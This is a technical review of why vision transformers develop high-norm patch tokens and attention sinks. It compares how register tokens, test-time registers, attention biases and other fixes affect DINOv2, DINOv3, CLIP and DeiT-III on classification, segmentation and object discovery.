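The next table compares the three methods on ImageNet classification, ADE20k segmentation and depth estimation on NYUd, a set of indoor scenes with measured depth. All scores come from linear probes on frozen networks. The depth score is an error, so lower is better.

| Network | Classification (%) | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Large | 84.3 | 46.6 | 0.378 |
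| with registers | 84.8 | 47.9 | 0.366 |
| OpenCLIP Base | 78.2 | 26.6 | 0.702 |
| with registers | 78.1 | 26.7 | 0.661 |
| DeiT-III Base | 84.7 | 38.9 | 0.511 |
| with registers | 84.7 | 39.1 | 0.512 |

Adding register tokens improves DINOv2 slightly on every task, most clearly on segmentation. OpenCLIP improves only on depth estimation, and DeiT-III shows no real change. OpenCLIP's accuracy at classifying images from category names, without a trained probe, barely changes, from 59.9% to 60.1%. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between networks are too small to mean much.

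Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2 Large with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers to find out how many a network needs. One register was enough to remove the visible spots from the attention maps, and it gave most of the benefit for segmentation and depth estimation. Performance on these two tasks peaked at an intermediate number, whereas classification kept improving with more registers. They chose four, a compromise between these results, and later networks copied that number.

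Classification may improve for reasons unrelated to high-norm tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested the released DINOv2 networks and found that the versions with registers scored higher at every size:

| DINOv2 size | With registers (%) | Gain over the version without (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.65 | 0.50 |
| Base | 84.71 | 0.38 |
| Large | 86.80 | 0.68 |
| giant | 87.29 | 0.39 |

The Small and Base networks gain about as much as the giant one, although they had no high-norm tokens to remove. The register tokens may be useful in themselves, or the smaller networks may have learned from a better teacher.

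### The comparison with CLIP

OpenCLIP and DeiT-III have high-norm tokens at size Base, but DINOv2 does not. Baxevanakis and colleagues found them even in a Small DeiT-III network, and the norms in OpenCLIP Base were higher than in OpenCLIP Huge. Network size alone therefore does not determine whether high-norm tokens appear.

Captions are not necessary for high-norm tokens either, since the tokens also appear in DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. Captions might still cause the tokens to appear in smaller networks, but labels have the same effect. Unlike DINOv2, CLIP and DeiT-III both learn from people's descriptions of the image and have no loss on the patch tokens. The missing patch loss cannot be enough to cause the tokens, because DINO also has no patch loss and shows no high-norm tokens at Base size.

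DINO has no high-norm tokens, and Darcet and colleagues call it an exception among modern vision transformers. Its size could explain this, because Caron and colleagues trained DINO only at sizes Small and Base, and DINOv2 has no high-norm tokens at those sizes either. Measuring the norms in a fully trained DINO network of size Large or above would show whether the method or the size is responsible.

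High-norm tokens hold similar information in CLIP and DINOv2. In OpenCLIP Base, Baxevanakis and colleagues could classify ImageNet images with 69.5% accuracy from a high-norm token and 59.2% from a normal one. High-norm tokens were also much worse for reconstructing pixels. The position results were less clear, because a probe predicted the exact position slightly more often for high-norm tokens (8.2% against 6.8%) but with a larger average error (6.4 patches against 3.9). Even normal patch tokens in CLIP hold little exact position information, whereas the probe was right for 45.5% of those in DINOv2 ViT-g. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this difference to DINOv2's masked-patch loss.

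Object discovery produced the sharpest difference between the models. These are the percentages of images in which LOST found a correct box:

| Network | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Large | 35.3 | 40.2 | 26.9 |
| with registers | 55.4 | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| OpenCLIP Base | 38.8 | 44.3 | 31.0 |
| with registers | 37.1 | 42.0 | 27.9 |
| DeiT-III Base | 11.7 | 13.1 | 10.7 |
| with registers | 27.1 | 32.7 | 25.1 |

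Registers raise DINOv2's score on VOC 2007 by 20 points and more than double DeiT-III's. OpenCLIP scores slightly lower with registers on all three datasets.

Darcet and colleagues gave LOST the keys for DINOv2 but the values for OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. They plotted LOST's similarity scores for an example image in OpenCLIP without registers, and the high-norm tokens appeared as spots in the background for keys and queries but not for values. They concluded that these tokens seem to lie in the null space of OpenCLIP's value projection, meaning that the value matrix $W_V$ maps them to zero.

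Suppose a high-norm token is the sum of an ordinary part $a$ and a very long part $b$. If $W_V b = 0$, then $W_V(a + b) = W_V a$, so the long part doesn't contribute to the value. Layer normalization rescales the token first, which makes the value shorter than it would otherwise be but leaves its direction about the same. LOST picks its seed by the signs of dot products, which don't depend on the vectors' lengths, so the high-norm token no longer distorts that choice.

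This explains why registers had so little to fix in the OpenCLIP test. Registers might well have helped OpenCLIP too if the test had used keys instead of values. This account does not explain the small drop in OpenCLIP's scores, which could be ordinary variation between two training runs. It is also based on inspecting maps, and Darcet and colleagues left the null space itself for future work.

The filtering also means that a high-norm patch can be bright on one of CLIP's attention maps and still add little to the class token.

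Even with registers, DINOv2 scores below DINO's 61.9% on VOC 2007. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with TokenCut, a different method that splits the patches into two groups by similarity. They used the final patch tokens of every network and the best similarity threshold for each.

| Network | Training signal | Correct boxes on VOC 2007 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | Images alone | 66.1 |
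| DINO ViT-S/16 | Images alone | 61.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 with registers | Images alone | 55.6 |
| Web-DINO, 7 billion parameters | Images alone | 26.1 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-g/16 | Captions | 20.5 |
| Perception Encoder (core) ViT-G/14 | Captions | 14.2 |

Both caption-trained networks do badly here, but so does Web-DINO, a large network trained without text, so training on images alone does not guarantee patch tokens that separate objects well. The low scores of SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder cannot be compared directly with OpenCLIP's 38.8%, because the OpenCLIP test used values and a different method.

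### What the registers take on

Darcet and colleagues found that the registers in DINOv2 had different attention maps in the last layer. In some selected images, individual registers attended to different objects, although nothing in the training required it. Averaged over many images, one register attended more to the borders and another to the upper part of the picture. All the registers attended to broad areas, as the class token does, while a typical patch token attends mostly to a small region. The attention to separate objects was shown only in selected images, so it remains unclear whether a given register has a consistent role.

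Registers hold information about image categories, but it seems to duplicate what the class token already holds. When Baxevanakis and colleagues added the four registers to the inputs of classifiers that used the class token and the average patch token, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 82.1% for DINOv2 Small and rose from 86.6% to 86.7% for Large.

Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained linear probes to predict simple properties of an image from DINOv2. A probe on the average patch token explained 73.5% of the variation in the image's mean colour, and adding the registers raised this to 82.0%. When the probe received every patch token separately, adding the registers raised the figure from 57.3% to 66.3%.

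They then trained networks to reconstruct images. A network that received only the four registers recovered some of the colours and textures but lost most of the objects and layout. In another experiment, they kept all of an image's patch tokens and gradually replaced its registers with those of a second image. The brightness of the reconstruction moved towards that of the second image in 19 of 20 cases. DINOv2 evidently retains information about overall colour, even though training on colour-shifted images encourages it to ignore this information.

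Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, tested how much the rest of the network depends on registers. In layer 8 of DINOv2 Small, they replaced registers, one after another, with their average values. Replacing one register lowered the similarity to the network's original representations by about 0.01, and replacing a second lowered it by about 0.50. The network thus appears able to do without one register but not two. Whether larger networks behave the same way is unknown.

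### Registers in later models

DINOv3 uses four registers by default. During development, Siméoni and colleagues compared ways of dealing with high-norm tokens by training versions of the network with 7 billion parameters for 150,000 steps. Without a countermeasure, the tokens appeared in the sky and other plain areas, as they had in DINOv2, but registers removed them.

| Countermeasure in DINOv3 | Segmentation | Classification (%) |
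|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 86.4 |
| Four registers | 53.0 | 86.6 |
| Attention bias | 52.7 | 86.5 |
| Value gating | 52.2 | 86.3 |

An attention bias adds one learned key $k'$ and one learned value $v'$ to every head. A head can direct attention to this pair when little in the image is relevant, much like attending to a register, but no extra token passes through the network. Value gating instead adds a learned vector to the head's output. In DINOv3, the attention bias did not remove all high-norm patches.

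Removing the high-norm tokens had almost no effect on either score, and segmentation was best with no countermeasure. This is weaker support for registers than the 1.3-point gain in DINOv2 Large. But the runs were much shorter than DINOv3's main training of a million steps, so they may understate the harm that high-norm tokens do later in training.

Even with registers, stable patch norms do not guarantee good local features. When DINOv3 was trained past about 200,000 steps, its segmentation got worse while its classification kept improving. The patch norms stayed stable, but the patch tokens grew more similar to the class token and less specific to their own location. Siméoni and colleagues addressed this with Gram anchoring, an added loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. With the best settings, it raised the segmentation score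 from 50.3 to 55.7.

Several other recent models also include registers:

- Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ViT-5*, use four by default in an updated vision transformer that they train on labels. Plain registers lowered the accuracy of their Base network from 84.02% to 83.90%. It rose to 84.16% once the registers also received a form of position encoding.
- *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports high-norm tokens in large-scale CLIP training. Adding registers improved accuracy by 0.8% on the video dataset Kinetics-700 and by 0.3% on images.
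- *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a network that adds registers to each of several input images and uses them to exchange information between the images. It keeps their final values for later tasks instead of discarding them.

Registers are still far from universal. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) uses attention biases in its own DINOv2-style training. Wang and colleagues describe the image networks of SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL, two recent image-text models, as essentially the original vision transformer. Jiang and colleagues found a way to add a register to a network trained without them, with no retraining, by redirecting the activity of a few register neurons.

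## What creates high-norm tokens and what they are for

In both OpenCLIP and DINOv2, Jiang and colleagues found that a small set of feed-forward neurons produces the high-norm tokens. These neurons are very active at exactly the patches that become high-norm, and moving their activity to another patch makes that patch high-norm instead. Moving it to a blank extra token gives a trained network a register without retraining.

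Researchers disagree more about what the tokens do. Darcet and colleagues proposed that they store information about the whole image. Others describe them as a constant that attention heads can use as a default, or as a symptom of image-level training that spreads the meaning of the picture into background patches. For classification, the evidence favours the constant, because the networks seem to classify just as well without the information the tokens hold about the image.

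### The neurons behind the jump

Jiang and colleagues worked mainly with OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, whose 12 layers they number from 0 to 11. They ran 1,000 ImageNet images through it and recorded the largest patch norm after each attention and feed-forward sublayer. The norm jumps after the feed-forward sublayer of layer 6, just before strong attention from the class token to single patches appears.

They then compared the activity of layer 6's neurons at the highest-norm patch in each image with their activity at a random ordinary patch. Fewer than ten of the layer's 3,072 neurons were consistently very active at the highest-norm patch. Maps of these neurons' activity match the locations of all the high-norm patches in an image almost perfectly, not just the highest-norm one.

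Some neurons in earlier layers have the same activity pattern, and changing them changes the activity in layer 6. The search for register neurons therefore covers the layers before the jump:

1. In each image, mark the patches whose output norm exceeds a threshold (75 for OpenCLIP).
2. For every neuron in layers 0 to 5, average its activity over the marked patches.
3. Average the result over all images and keep the ten highest-scoring neurons.

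For neuron $n$ in layer $\ell$, with $M$ images and marked patches $O_i$ in image $i$, the score is

$$s_{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|O_i|} \sum_{p \in O_i} a_{\ell,n}(i, p)$$

where $a_{\ell,n}(i,p)$ is the neuron's activity at patch $p$. A high score does not prove that a neuron creates high-norm tokens. A neuron that is very active everywhere would also score well, because the formula ignores ordinary patches. The proof has to come from changing the neurons.

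### Moving a high-norm token

For each register neuron, Jiang and colleagues took its highest activity anywhere in the image, copied that value to a chosen patch, and set the neuron to zero at all other patches. The chosen patch became high-norm and attracted the class token's attention, while the other patches stayed normal. By choosing several patches at once, they could arrange the high-norm tokens in a heart shape.

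The same operation on randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when those neurons were given the register neurons' large activity values. High activity is therefore not enough. The effect also depends on what a neuron adds to the token, which is its own fixed vector multiplied by its activity. In the register neurons that were inspected, the fixed vectors have large entries at the same few of their 768 positions, unlike those of random neurons.

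Moving the tokens also shows what happens to a patch that becomes high-norm. CLIP often misclassifies a photographed object when the name of a different object is written on it. In a set of about 1,000 such photographs, the writing misled OpenAI's CLIP 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm tokens onto the patches with the writing, this fell to 7.5%, almost the same as when the writing was covered with a plain colour (7.6%).

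Making a patch high-norm thus removes most of its local content from the computation. Darcet and colleagues had used probes to show that high-norm patches lack local information, but had not shown whether the high norm was the cause.

### A register without retraining

A test-time register is an extra token, initialized to zero, that receives the register neurons' activity that would otherwise go to the patches. In the experiments, it took on the high norm and the class token's attention, and the patches no longer had outliers. Initializing it with random values or the average patch instead made little difference.

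The table compares networks on ImageNet classification, ADE20K segmentation, depth estimation on NYUd, and object discovery with LOST on VOC 2007.

| Network | Classification (%) | Segmentation | Depth error | Correct boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Large | 86.3 | 48.2 | 0.387 | 32.2 |
| with trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 0.382 | 56.2 |
| with a test-time register | 86.3 | 49.1 | 0.378 | 53.8 |
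| OpenCLIP | 77.4 | 40.2 | 0.603 | 30.8 |
| with a test-time register | 77.5 | 40.3 | 0.595 | 30.9 |

In DINOv2, the test-time register matches trained registers on segmentation and recovers most of their gain in object discovery. This is cleaner evidence than a comparison of two separately trained networks, because adding the test-time register does not change the weights. The test-time register does not improve classification, so the 0.4 points that trained registers add there may come from differences between the two training runs, as Jiang and colleagues suggest.

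The edit does not improve OpenCLIP's object discovery, and neither did trained registers. This time the test used whichever of the keys, queries and values from the last four layers scored best. The value maps were already fairly clean before the edit, which supports the explanation that CLIP's value matrices filter out most of the high-norm content.

Jiang and colleagues averaged the class-token attention maps of the last layer's heads and scored the result as an outline of the main object in 4,276 ImageNet images. OpenCLIP's maps improved in overlap with the object, from 34.7 to 40.0, although the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. DINOv2's overlap hardly changed (38.3 to 38.9).

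They also added a test-time register to the CLIP network inside LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a language model that takes images as input. The language model's average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and stray bright spots disappeared from its attention maps over the image.

### The mechanism in DINOv2

The same procedure works in DINOv2 ViT-L/14, with different settings:

| | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 |
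|---|---|---|
| Layers, counted from 0 | 0 to 11 | 0 to 23 |
| Norms jump after the feed-forward part of | Layer 6 | Layer 17 |
| Very active neurons in that layer | Fewer than 10 | Fewer than 25 |
| Layers searched for register neurons | 0 to 5 | 0 to 17 |
| Neurons moved | 10 | 45 |
| Norms at the network's output | Still high | Much lower than in layer 22 |

The jump comes later in DINOv2, about three quarters of the way through the network instead of just past the middle. The two networks differ in size, data and training method, so the table doesn't show which of these causes the delay. The mechanism does not depend on captions.

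The last row may explain why Baxevanakis and colleagues found bright attention spots without unusual norms in the released DINOv2 Large network. They measured norms at the output of the last layer. Jiang and colleagues found that the largest norms in this network drop in that layer, and had to use layer 22 to identify the high-norm patches. The heads of the last layer take the output of layer 22 as input, so the patches probably still had high norms when those heads attended to them.

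### The replication, claim by claim

Baxevanakis and colleagues split Darcet and colleagues' paper into five claims and tested them on more networks, including Swin and PVT, two hierarchical transformers that merge patches into a coarser grid as the image passes through. In each network, they counted the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as high-norm, whether or not those tokens formed a separate group.

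| Claim | DINOv2 giant | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Bright spots in attention maps are high-norm tokens | Confirmed | Not always, as in DINOv2 Large |
| Large networks develop high-norm tokens | Confirmed | Many small ones do too, including Swin and PVT networks with under 90 million parameters |
| The tokens appear where neighbouring patches look alike | Confirmed | True of DeiT-III Medium and OpenCLIP Base, barely of Swin, not of PVT |
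| They hold little local but much global information | Confirmed | Mostly true of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, mixed in Swin and PVT |
| Registers remove the spots without harming accuracy | Confirmed | Accuracy also held up in the smaller DINOv2 networks |

The fourth claim fails in both hierarchical networks, but in different ways. In Swin, high-norm tokens were slightly better than normal ones for classification (76.2% against 74.1%) and also for reconstructing pixels, so they had not lost their local content. In PVT, they were worse for classification (63.5% against 69.3%), yet a probe identified their position in the grid 100% of the time.

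PVT's perfect score may not show that its high-norm tokens encode position. Its final grid has only 49 positions, so the top 2% amounts to about one token per image. If that token is nearly always in the same place, a probe can predict its position without using any positional information in the token. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the score to PVT's convolutions, which preserve positional information, and report that accuracy rises steadily with the norm.

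The description of high-norm tokens holds up well across ordinary vision transformers, whether they are trained on images alone, with captions or with labels. The replication does not establish why the tokens arise.

### Do the tokens store information about the image?

The case for storage depends on linear probes. In DINOv2 Large, Jiang and colleagues predicted the ImageNet class from one token at a time:

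| Token | Correct class (%) |
|---|---|
| Class token | 85.6 |
| High-norm patch | 84.5 |
| Test-time register | 84.5 |
| Trained register | 83.1 |
| Patch in the middle of the image | 73.3 |

The test-time register starts as a row of zeros, so everything it holds about the image must have reached it through attention. It still ends up with about as much image information as a high-norm patch, so a high-norm token evidently does not need to start from a background patch. Probing a blank token without the register neurons' activity would be a useful control, since any extra token can collect some information by attending to the others.

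One can test whether the network also retrieves this information by replacing the token's content with something that is the same for every image and checking whether the network performs worse.

### A constant for attention heads

A head must attend to something, even when nothing in the image is relevant. A token that absorbs the spare attention and always passes on the same vector would solve this problem. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) defines an attention sink as a token that consistently receives a large share of the attention across layers.

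Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, linked attention sinks in language models to massive activations, a few entries in a token's vector that are far larger than all the others. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in the first token of a text and the first full stop. If $C$ is the set of tokens with massive activations, the result of a head for token $k$ has two parts:

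$$\sum_i p_{ki}\, v_i = \sum_{i \in C} p_{ki}\, v_i + \sum_{i \notin C} p_{ki}\, v_i$$

Here $p_{ki}$ is the attention weight and $v_i$ is the value. The part from $C$ was nearly identical for every token $k$ and very similar from text to text, so it works as a bias, a constant that the head adds regardless of the input.

To test this, they trained the language model GPT-2 with an attention bias (a learned key and value) in every head. It performed as well as ordinary GPT-2 but developed no massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that later work on language models identified whole heads that attend mostly to sinks and are nearly dormant.

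Sun and colleagues also examined three vision transformers of size Large. CLIP and DINOv2 had massive activations, but MAE had none. There were fewer than four per image, and their values barely changed between images. In CLIP, setting the two largest activations to zero significantly reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where the network classifies images by comparing them with category names, without a trained probe. Setting them to their average values made almost no difference. CLIP's accuracy therefore depends on these values being large but not on how they vary between images.

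That experiment changes only two numbers and leaves the rest of the token intact, so the token could still pass on information about the image. Jiang and colleagues ran a more complete test on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16:

| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Zero-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.3 |
| Register neurons set to zero | 55.6 |
| Set to zero, with a constant key and value added to each head | 71.3 |

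Setting the neurons to zero removes the high-norm tokens and lowers accuracy by more than a fifth. The constants in the last row are the average key and value of a test-time register over 1,000 images. Using them restores all the lost accuracy, and no high-norm token appears in any layer. Because the constants are the same for every image, CLIP does not need the image information in its high-norm tokens for this task.

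Trained registers in DINOv2 pass a similar test. Sun and colleagues replaced all four registers with their average values after every layer and measured ImageNet accuracy:

| DINOv2 with registers | Unchanged (%) | Registers fixed at their averages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| Base | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Large | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| giant | 87.0 | 87.0 |

In the giant network, the massive activations are all in a single register, which also receives most of the class token's attention in the last layer. A single constant may be enough for the heads. Jiang and colleagues combined the four trained registers of DINOv2 Large into one by keeping the largest entry at each position. In the last layer, the combined register's contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the contribution of all four. That is high but well below 1, so the registers probably do more than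 hold large values.

*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) adds evidence that the particular patch matters little. Vision transformers typically have two or three tokens with massive activations per image. Masking these tokens causes other suitable patches to take their place, in a roughly fixed order.

The attention bias that Siméoni and colleagues tried in DINOv3 left some high-norm patches in place, which does not fit this account well. If the patches were only a substitute for a missing bias, they should have disappeared, as high-norm tokens did in GPT-2.

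### How a constant can also carry information

The probes and the replacement tests are compatible. Suppose a high-norm token is the sum of a long vector $c$, the same for every image, and a short vector $u(x)$ that depends on the image $x$. Before a head reads the token, layer normalization divides it by roughly its own length. Leaving aside the details of that step, the head receives

$$\frac{c + u(x)}{\lVert c + u(x) \rVert} \approx \frac{c}{\lVert c \rVert} + \frac{u(x)}{\lVert c \rVert}$$

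If the constant part $c$ is ten times as long as the image-dependent part $u(x)$, heads read almost the same thing from the token for every image. But a linear probe can remove $c$ and magnify $u(x)$, so it can recover the image's class from a token that the network uses mainly as a constant.

Classification is also a narrow test of whether the information is useful. Drexlin and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct images from all of a network's patch tokens, with or without its registers. Including the registers reduced FID, which measures how much a set of reconstructions differs from real images, from 0.521 to 0.472 for DINOv2 and from 0.467 to 0.442 for DINOv3. In a separate comparison on 100 ImageNet categories, only 43% of the reduction in pixel error came from a better match in average colour, and the rest came from a better match in variation across the image.

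They then replaced each image's registers with the average registers of the training set. A measure of visible differences in structure and texture, where lower is better, rose from 0.104 to 0.129. This replacement hardly affects DINOv2's classification, but it clearly worsens reconstruction. But the decoder had learned to use registers, so the result does not show that DINOv2's own layers use the same image-specific details.

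Drexlin and colleagues suggest that registers may help classification by drawing information about the background and overall appearance away from the class and patch tokens. The fixed-register results fit this idea if the model doesn't use that information after it moves, but nobody has tested the idea directly.

### The texture account

Varma and colleagues propose that high-norm patches collect texture and background structure, while registers hold more high-level content. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent each token as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. A language model that accepts images then described the patches that activated each feature most.

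They also removed features and measured how much DINOv2's representations changed. Removing the registers' five most active features reduced the similarity to the original representations by 48.17%. For the high-norm patches, the reduction was 0.31%.

This is weak evidence about what the features mean. Removing the five least active register features had almost the same effect, a 47.05% reduction. The autoencoder for registers also reproduces the original tokens poorly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.63, so much of the damage could come from replacing the registers with inaccurate copies.

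Varma and colleagues studied DINOv2 Small, which has no true high-norm tokens. They used the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms in layer 8, and these may be ordinary background patches. If so, we could learn little about the high-norm tokens of larger networks from evidence that these patches represent texture.

Varma and colleagues saw similarity drop sharply after averaging a second register. This seems to conflict with the constant-bias account, because Sun and colleagues fixed all four registers in every layer of a network of the same size and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. The patch tokens may have changed a lot while the class stayed easy to recognise, or the two averages may not be equivalent. Measuring both similarity and accuracy after the same intervention would settle the question.

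### Background patches as a shortcut

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) argues that high-norm tokens are a late symptom of a more general problem. An image-level loss does not specify which patches should represent the object, and attention can move information between any patches. Because background patches are plentiful, the network spreads the object's meaning into them and uses them as a shortcut to represent the whole image.

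Their test finds the patch token most similar to the class token and checks whether it lies inside a box around the object. The table gives the percentage of images where it does. For ResNet, a convolutional network without attention, the average of all patches replaces the class token.

| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
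| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | – |
| Captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

High-norm tokens cannot be the main reason for the low scores. DINO has none but scores only 45.3%, and registers remove the high norms from the other two transformers without raising their scores. The three transformers are within 6 points of each other, so captions make little difference here compared with architecture.

The timing supports the same conclusion. In a ViT-B/16 trained with labels, the score stayed between about 42% and 44% throughout training, but Darcet and colleagues saw high-norm tokens in DINOv2 only after the first third of training.

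Shi and colleagues also covered parts of the input image. Covering the half of the patches most similar to the class token slightly improved the label-trained network's accuracy, while covering the least similar patches reduced it sharply. Accuracy evidently does not depend on the original content of the background patches that resemble the class token. The information that makes them similar to it must have come from elsewhere in the image. This is close to Darcet and colleagues' idea of reused patches but applies to many more of them.

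Limiting how far attention can reach should reduce the effect. When Shi and colleagues restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-Small, the score rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

Their remedy computes each entry of the image representation by averaging only the patches whose values change least under a smoothing filter. Training with this method removed the high norms and raised the box score from 44.5% to 69.7% for DINO and from 39.8% to 50.1% for CLIP. Label-trained ViT-S/16 also improved at outlining VOC12 objects, from 29.5 to 41.9, but remained below ordinary DINO's 47.7.

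Most of the method's benefit seems to come from letting only some patches contribute to each token entry, and the smoothing may be less important. The smoothing filter runs along a token's entries, whose order is arbitrary in an ordinary transformer. On a segmentation test with a caption-trained network, taking the largest value of each entry across patches scored 71.9, close to the full method's 75.9, while averaging all patches scored 13.5.

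### Reading a class from single patches

A patch that resembles the class token does not necessarily indicate a fault. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) applied each network's classifier to its patch tokens one by one, as if each were the class token. For CLIP, they compared the patches with the text "a photo of a [category]". They counted how often patches on the object had a higher average score for the correct class than patches in the background.

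| Network | Without registers (%) | With registers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small | 96.7 | 97.7 |
| DINOv2 Base | 94.4 | 97.9 |
| DINOv2 Large | 63.5 | 41.1 |
| DINOv2 giant | 75.6 | 96.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2.0 | – |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 4.3 | – |

DINOv2 Large is an exception because its patches do not reliably separate object from background by class, with or without registers, although the network classifies whole images very well. Registers make this separation worse in Large and much better in the giant network, so high-norm tokens cannot explain the pattern across sizes. The official DINOv2 classifier takes both the class token and the average patch as input, but a new classifier trained on the class token alone gave similar results for Large (65.0% and 39.2%).

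In CLIP, the background nearly always scores higher than the object. Every other caption-trained network in the study had the same tendency, including one trained with a different loss that treats each image-caption pair separately. Training on labels can also produce it. The label-trained DeiT-B scored 92.2%, though the smaller DeiT-S scored 1.4%.

Schaffer and colleagues proved that both patterns can occur in networks that perform perfectly. They built a one-layer transformer for a simple classification task and included a factor $\alpha$ in its attention values. For every $\alpha > 0$ and every $\alpha \le -1$, other weights can compensate so that the class token produces the same optimal output. On average, the object's patches score higher when $\alpha$ is positive, and the background's patches score higher when $\alpha \le -1$. These networks all have the same training loss, so a bright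 background in such a map does not by itself reveal a shortcut.

A few unusual background patches could explain two seemingly contradictory results for label-trained ViT-B/16. Schaffer and colleagues compared average scores and found them higher on the object in about 98% of images. Shi and colleagues looked only at the most similar patch and found it outside the object's box in more than half.

### Separate processing for class and patch tokens

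In *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to class and patch tokens passing through the same weights despite their different roles. They found that in DINOv2 and DeiT-III, the layer normalization before attention already separates the two kinds of token. It can do this because class and patch tokens have their largest entries in different dimensions, and the normalization has a separate learned scale for each dimension.

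They gave the class token its own normalization weights in every layer and its own query, key and value matrices in the first third of the network. This adds 8% to the number of parameters but no computation. They then trained DINOv2 Large with each way of handling high-norm tokens and measured segmentation on ADE20K:

| Handling of high-norm tokens | Shared weights | Partly separate weights |
|---|---|---|
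| None | 45.7 | 47.3 |
| Four registers | 45.6 | 47.5 |
| Attention bias | 46.2 | 48.4 |

Separate weights help by about 2 points in every row, while registers alone do not help on this benchmark. Much of what limits DINOv2's patch tokens therefore seems independent of the high-norm tokens. Classification accuracy changes by no more than 0.2 points. Separate weights helped less in networks trained on labels, where a Base network improved by only 0.9 points and a Large one did not improve.

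## Attention patterns under different training methods

In the last layers of DINO, most heads attend to the main object in a photograph. The late heads of CLIP and of networks trained on category labels mostly attend to a few scattered patches that seem unrelated to the main object. Attention in the early layers looks much more similar across these networks.

Networks trained on labels group with CLIP, so language does not explain this split. On images with several objects, DINOv2 also follows the same processing order as CLIP, although it was trained without captions. DINO showed no such order on the harder of two tasks.

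### Six networks of the same size

Walmer and colleagues compared six ViT-B/16 networks: DINO, CLIP, a label-trained network, MAE, BEiT and MoCo-v3, a later version of MoCo for transformers. They ran 5,000 ImageNet photographs through each network, 100 from each of 50 categories. CLIP and the label-trained network were trained on much larger datasets than the other four, which used only ImageNet-1k without its labels.

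One of their measures, the average attention distance, records how far a head reads. If patch $i$ lies at position $r_i$ in a square with sides of length 1, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight with which it reads from patch $j$, the distance for $N$ patches is

$$D = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert$$

A head whose patches attend only to themselves scores 0. On a 14 × 14 grid, a head scores about 0.07 if each patch attends only to a patch directly beside it, and about 0.52 if each patch attends evenly to the whole image.

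All six networks have many long-range heads in their first layers, and the average attention distance then falls around layers 3 to 6. It rises again in DINO, MoCo-v3, CLIP and the label-trained network, whose last layers contain only long-range heads. In MAE and BEiT it stays lower, and the late layers mix short-range and long-range heads, because both models have to fill in hidden patches and so need local detail even in the last layers. In a wider set of 20 networks, the training method affected how attention distance changes across layers far more than network size or patch width did.

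DINO and CLIP look similar on this measure, but the measure only records distance. A head that attends to a dog on the far side of the image can score the same as one that attends to an empty corner.

### Heads that read from a neighbour

Some heads attend to a particular neighbour of each patch, such as the one directly above. Averaging their attention maps over all patches would hide this, because that neighbour is in a different position for each patch. Walmer and colleagues shifted each map to put the attending patch at the centre before averaging. A head that always attends to the patch directly above then produces a bright spot just above the centre of the averaged map.

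The shifted maps show several kinds of local attention. Some heads attend almost entirely to the reading patch itself, some to a soft area around it, and some to a strip along its row or column. Others, called offset local attention heads, attend to a spot to one side of the patch, always in the same direction. Walmer and colleagues found offset heads in all 20 networks. In DINO, CLIP, MoCo-v3 and the label-trained networks, these heads usually occur only in the first three to six layers, while MAE and BEiT also have them in deeper layers. A few of the larger networks have heads with a diagonal offset.

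Offset heads can detect how features are arranged in an image. A convolutional network automatically checks whether an eye is above a nose because its filters have a fixed spatial layout. A transformer has no such filters, and a head that attends equally in all directions can detect that a nose is nearby but not that it is below the eye. Walmer and colleagues conclude that offset heads are probably necessary for vision transformers because every network they examined has them. This suggests that the heads are useful, but removing them and measuring the drop in performance would be a better test of necessity.

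This is a role that DINO and CLIP clearly share, in roughly the same layers. It requires neither captions nor labels.

### What happens in the later layers

Walmer and colleagues also measured how well attention fits objects in every layer. They applied Caron and colleagues' 60% rule to about 5,300 images with hand-drawn masks and took the best head in each layer. In all six networks, the overlap stops rising around layers 3 to 6, so by then each network has at least one head that separates the object from its background. CLIP and the label-trained network score nearly as high as the others at this depth.

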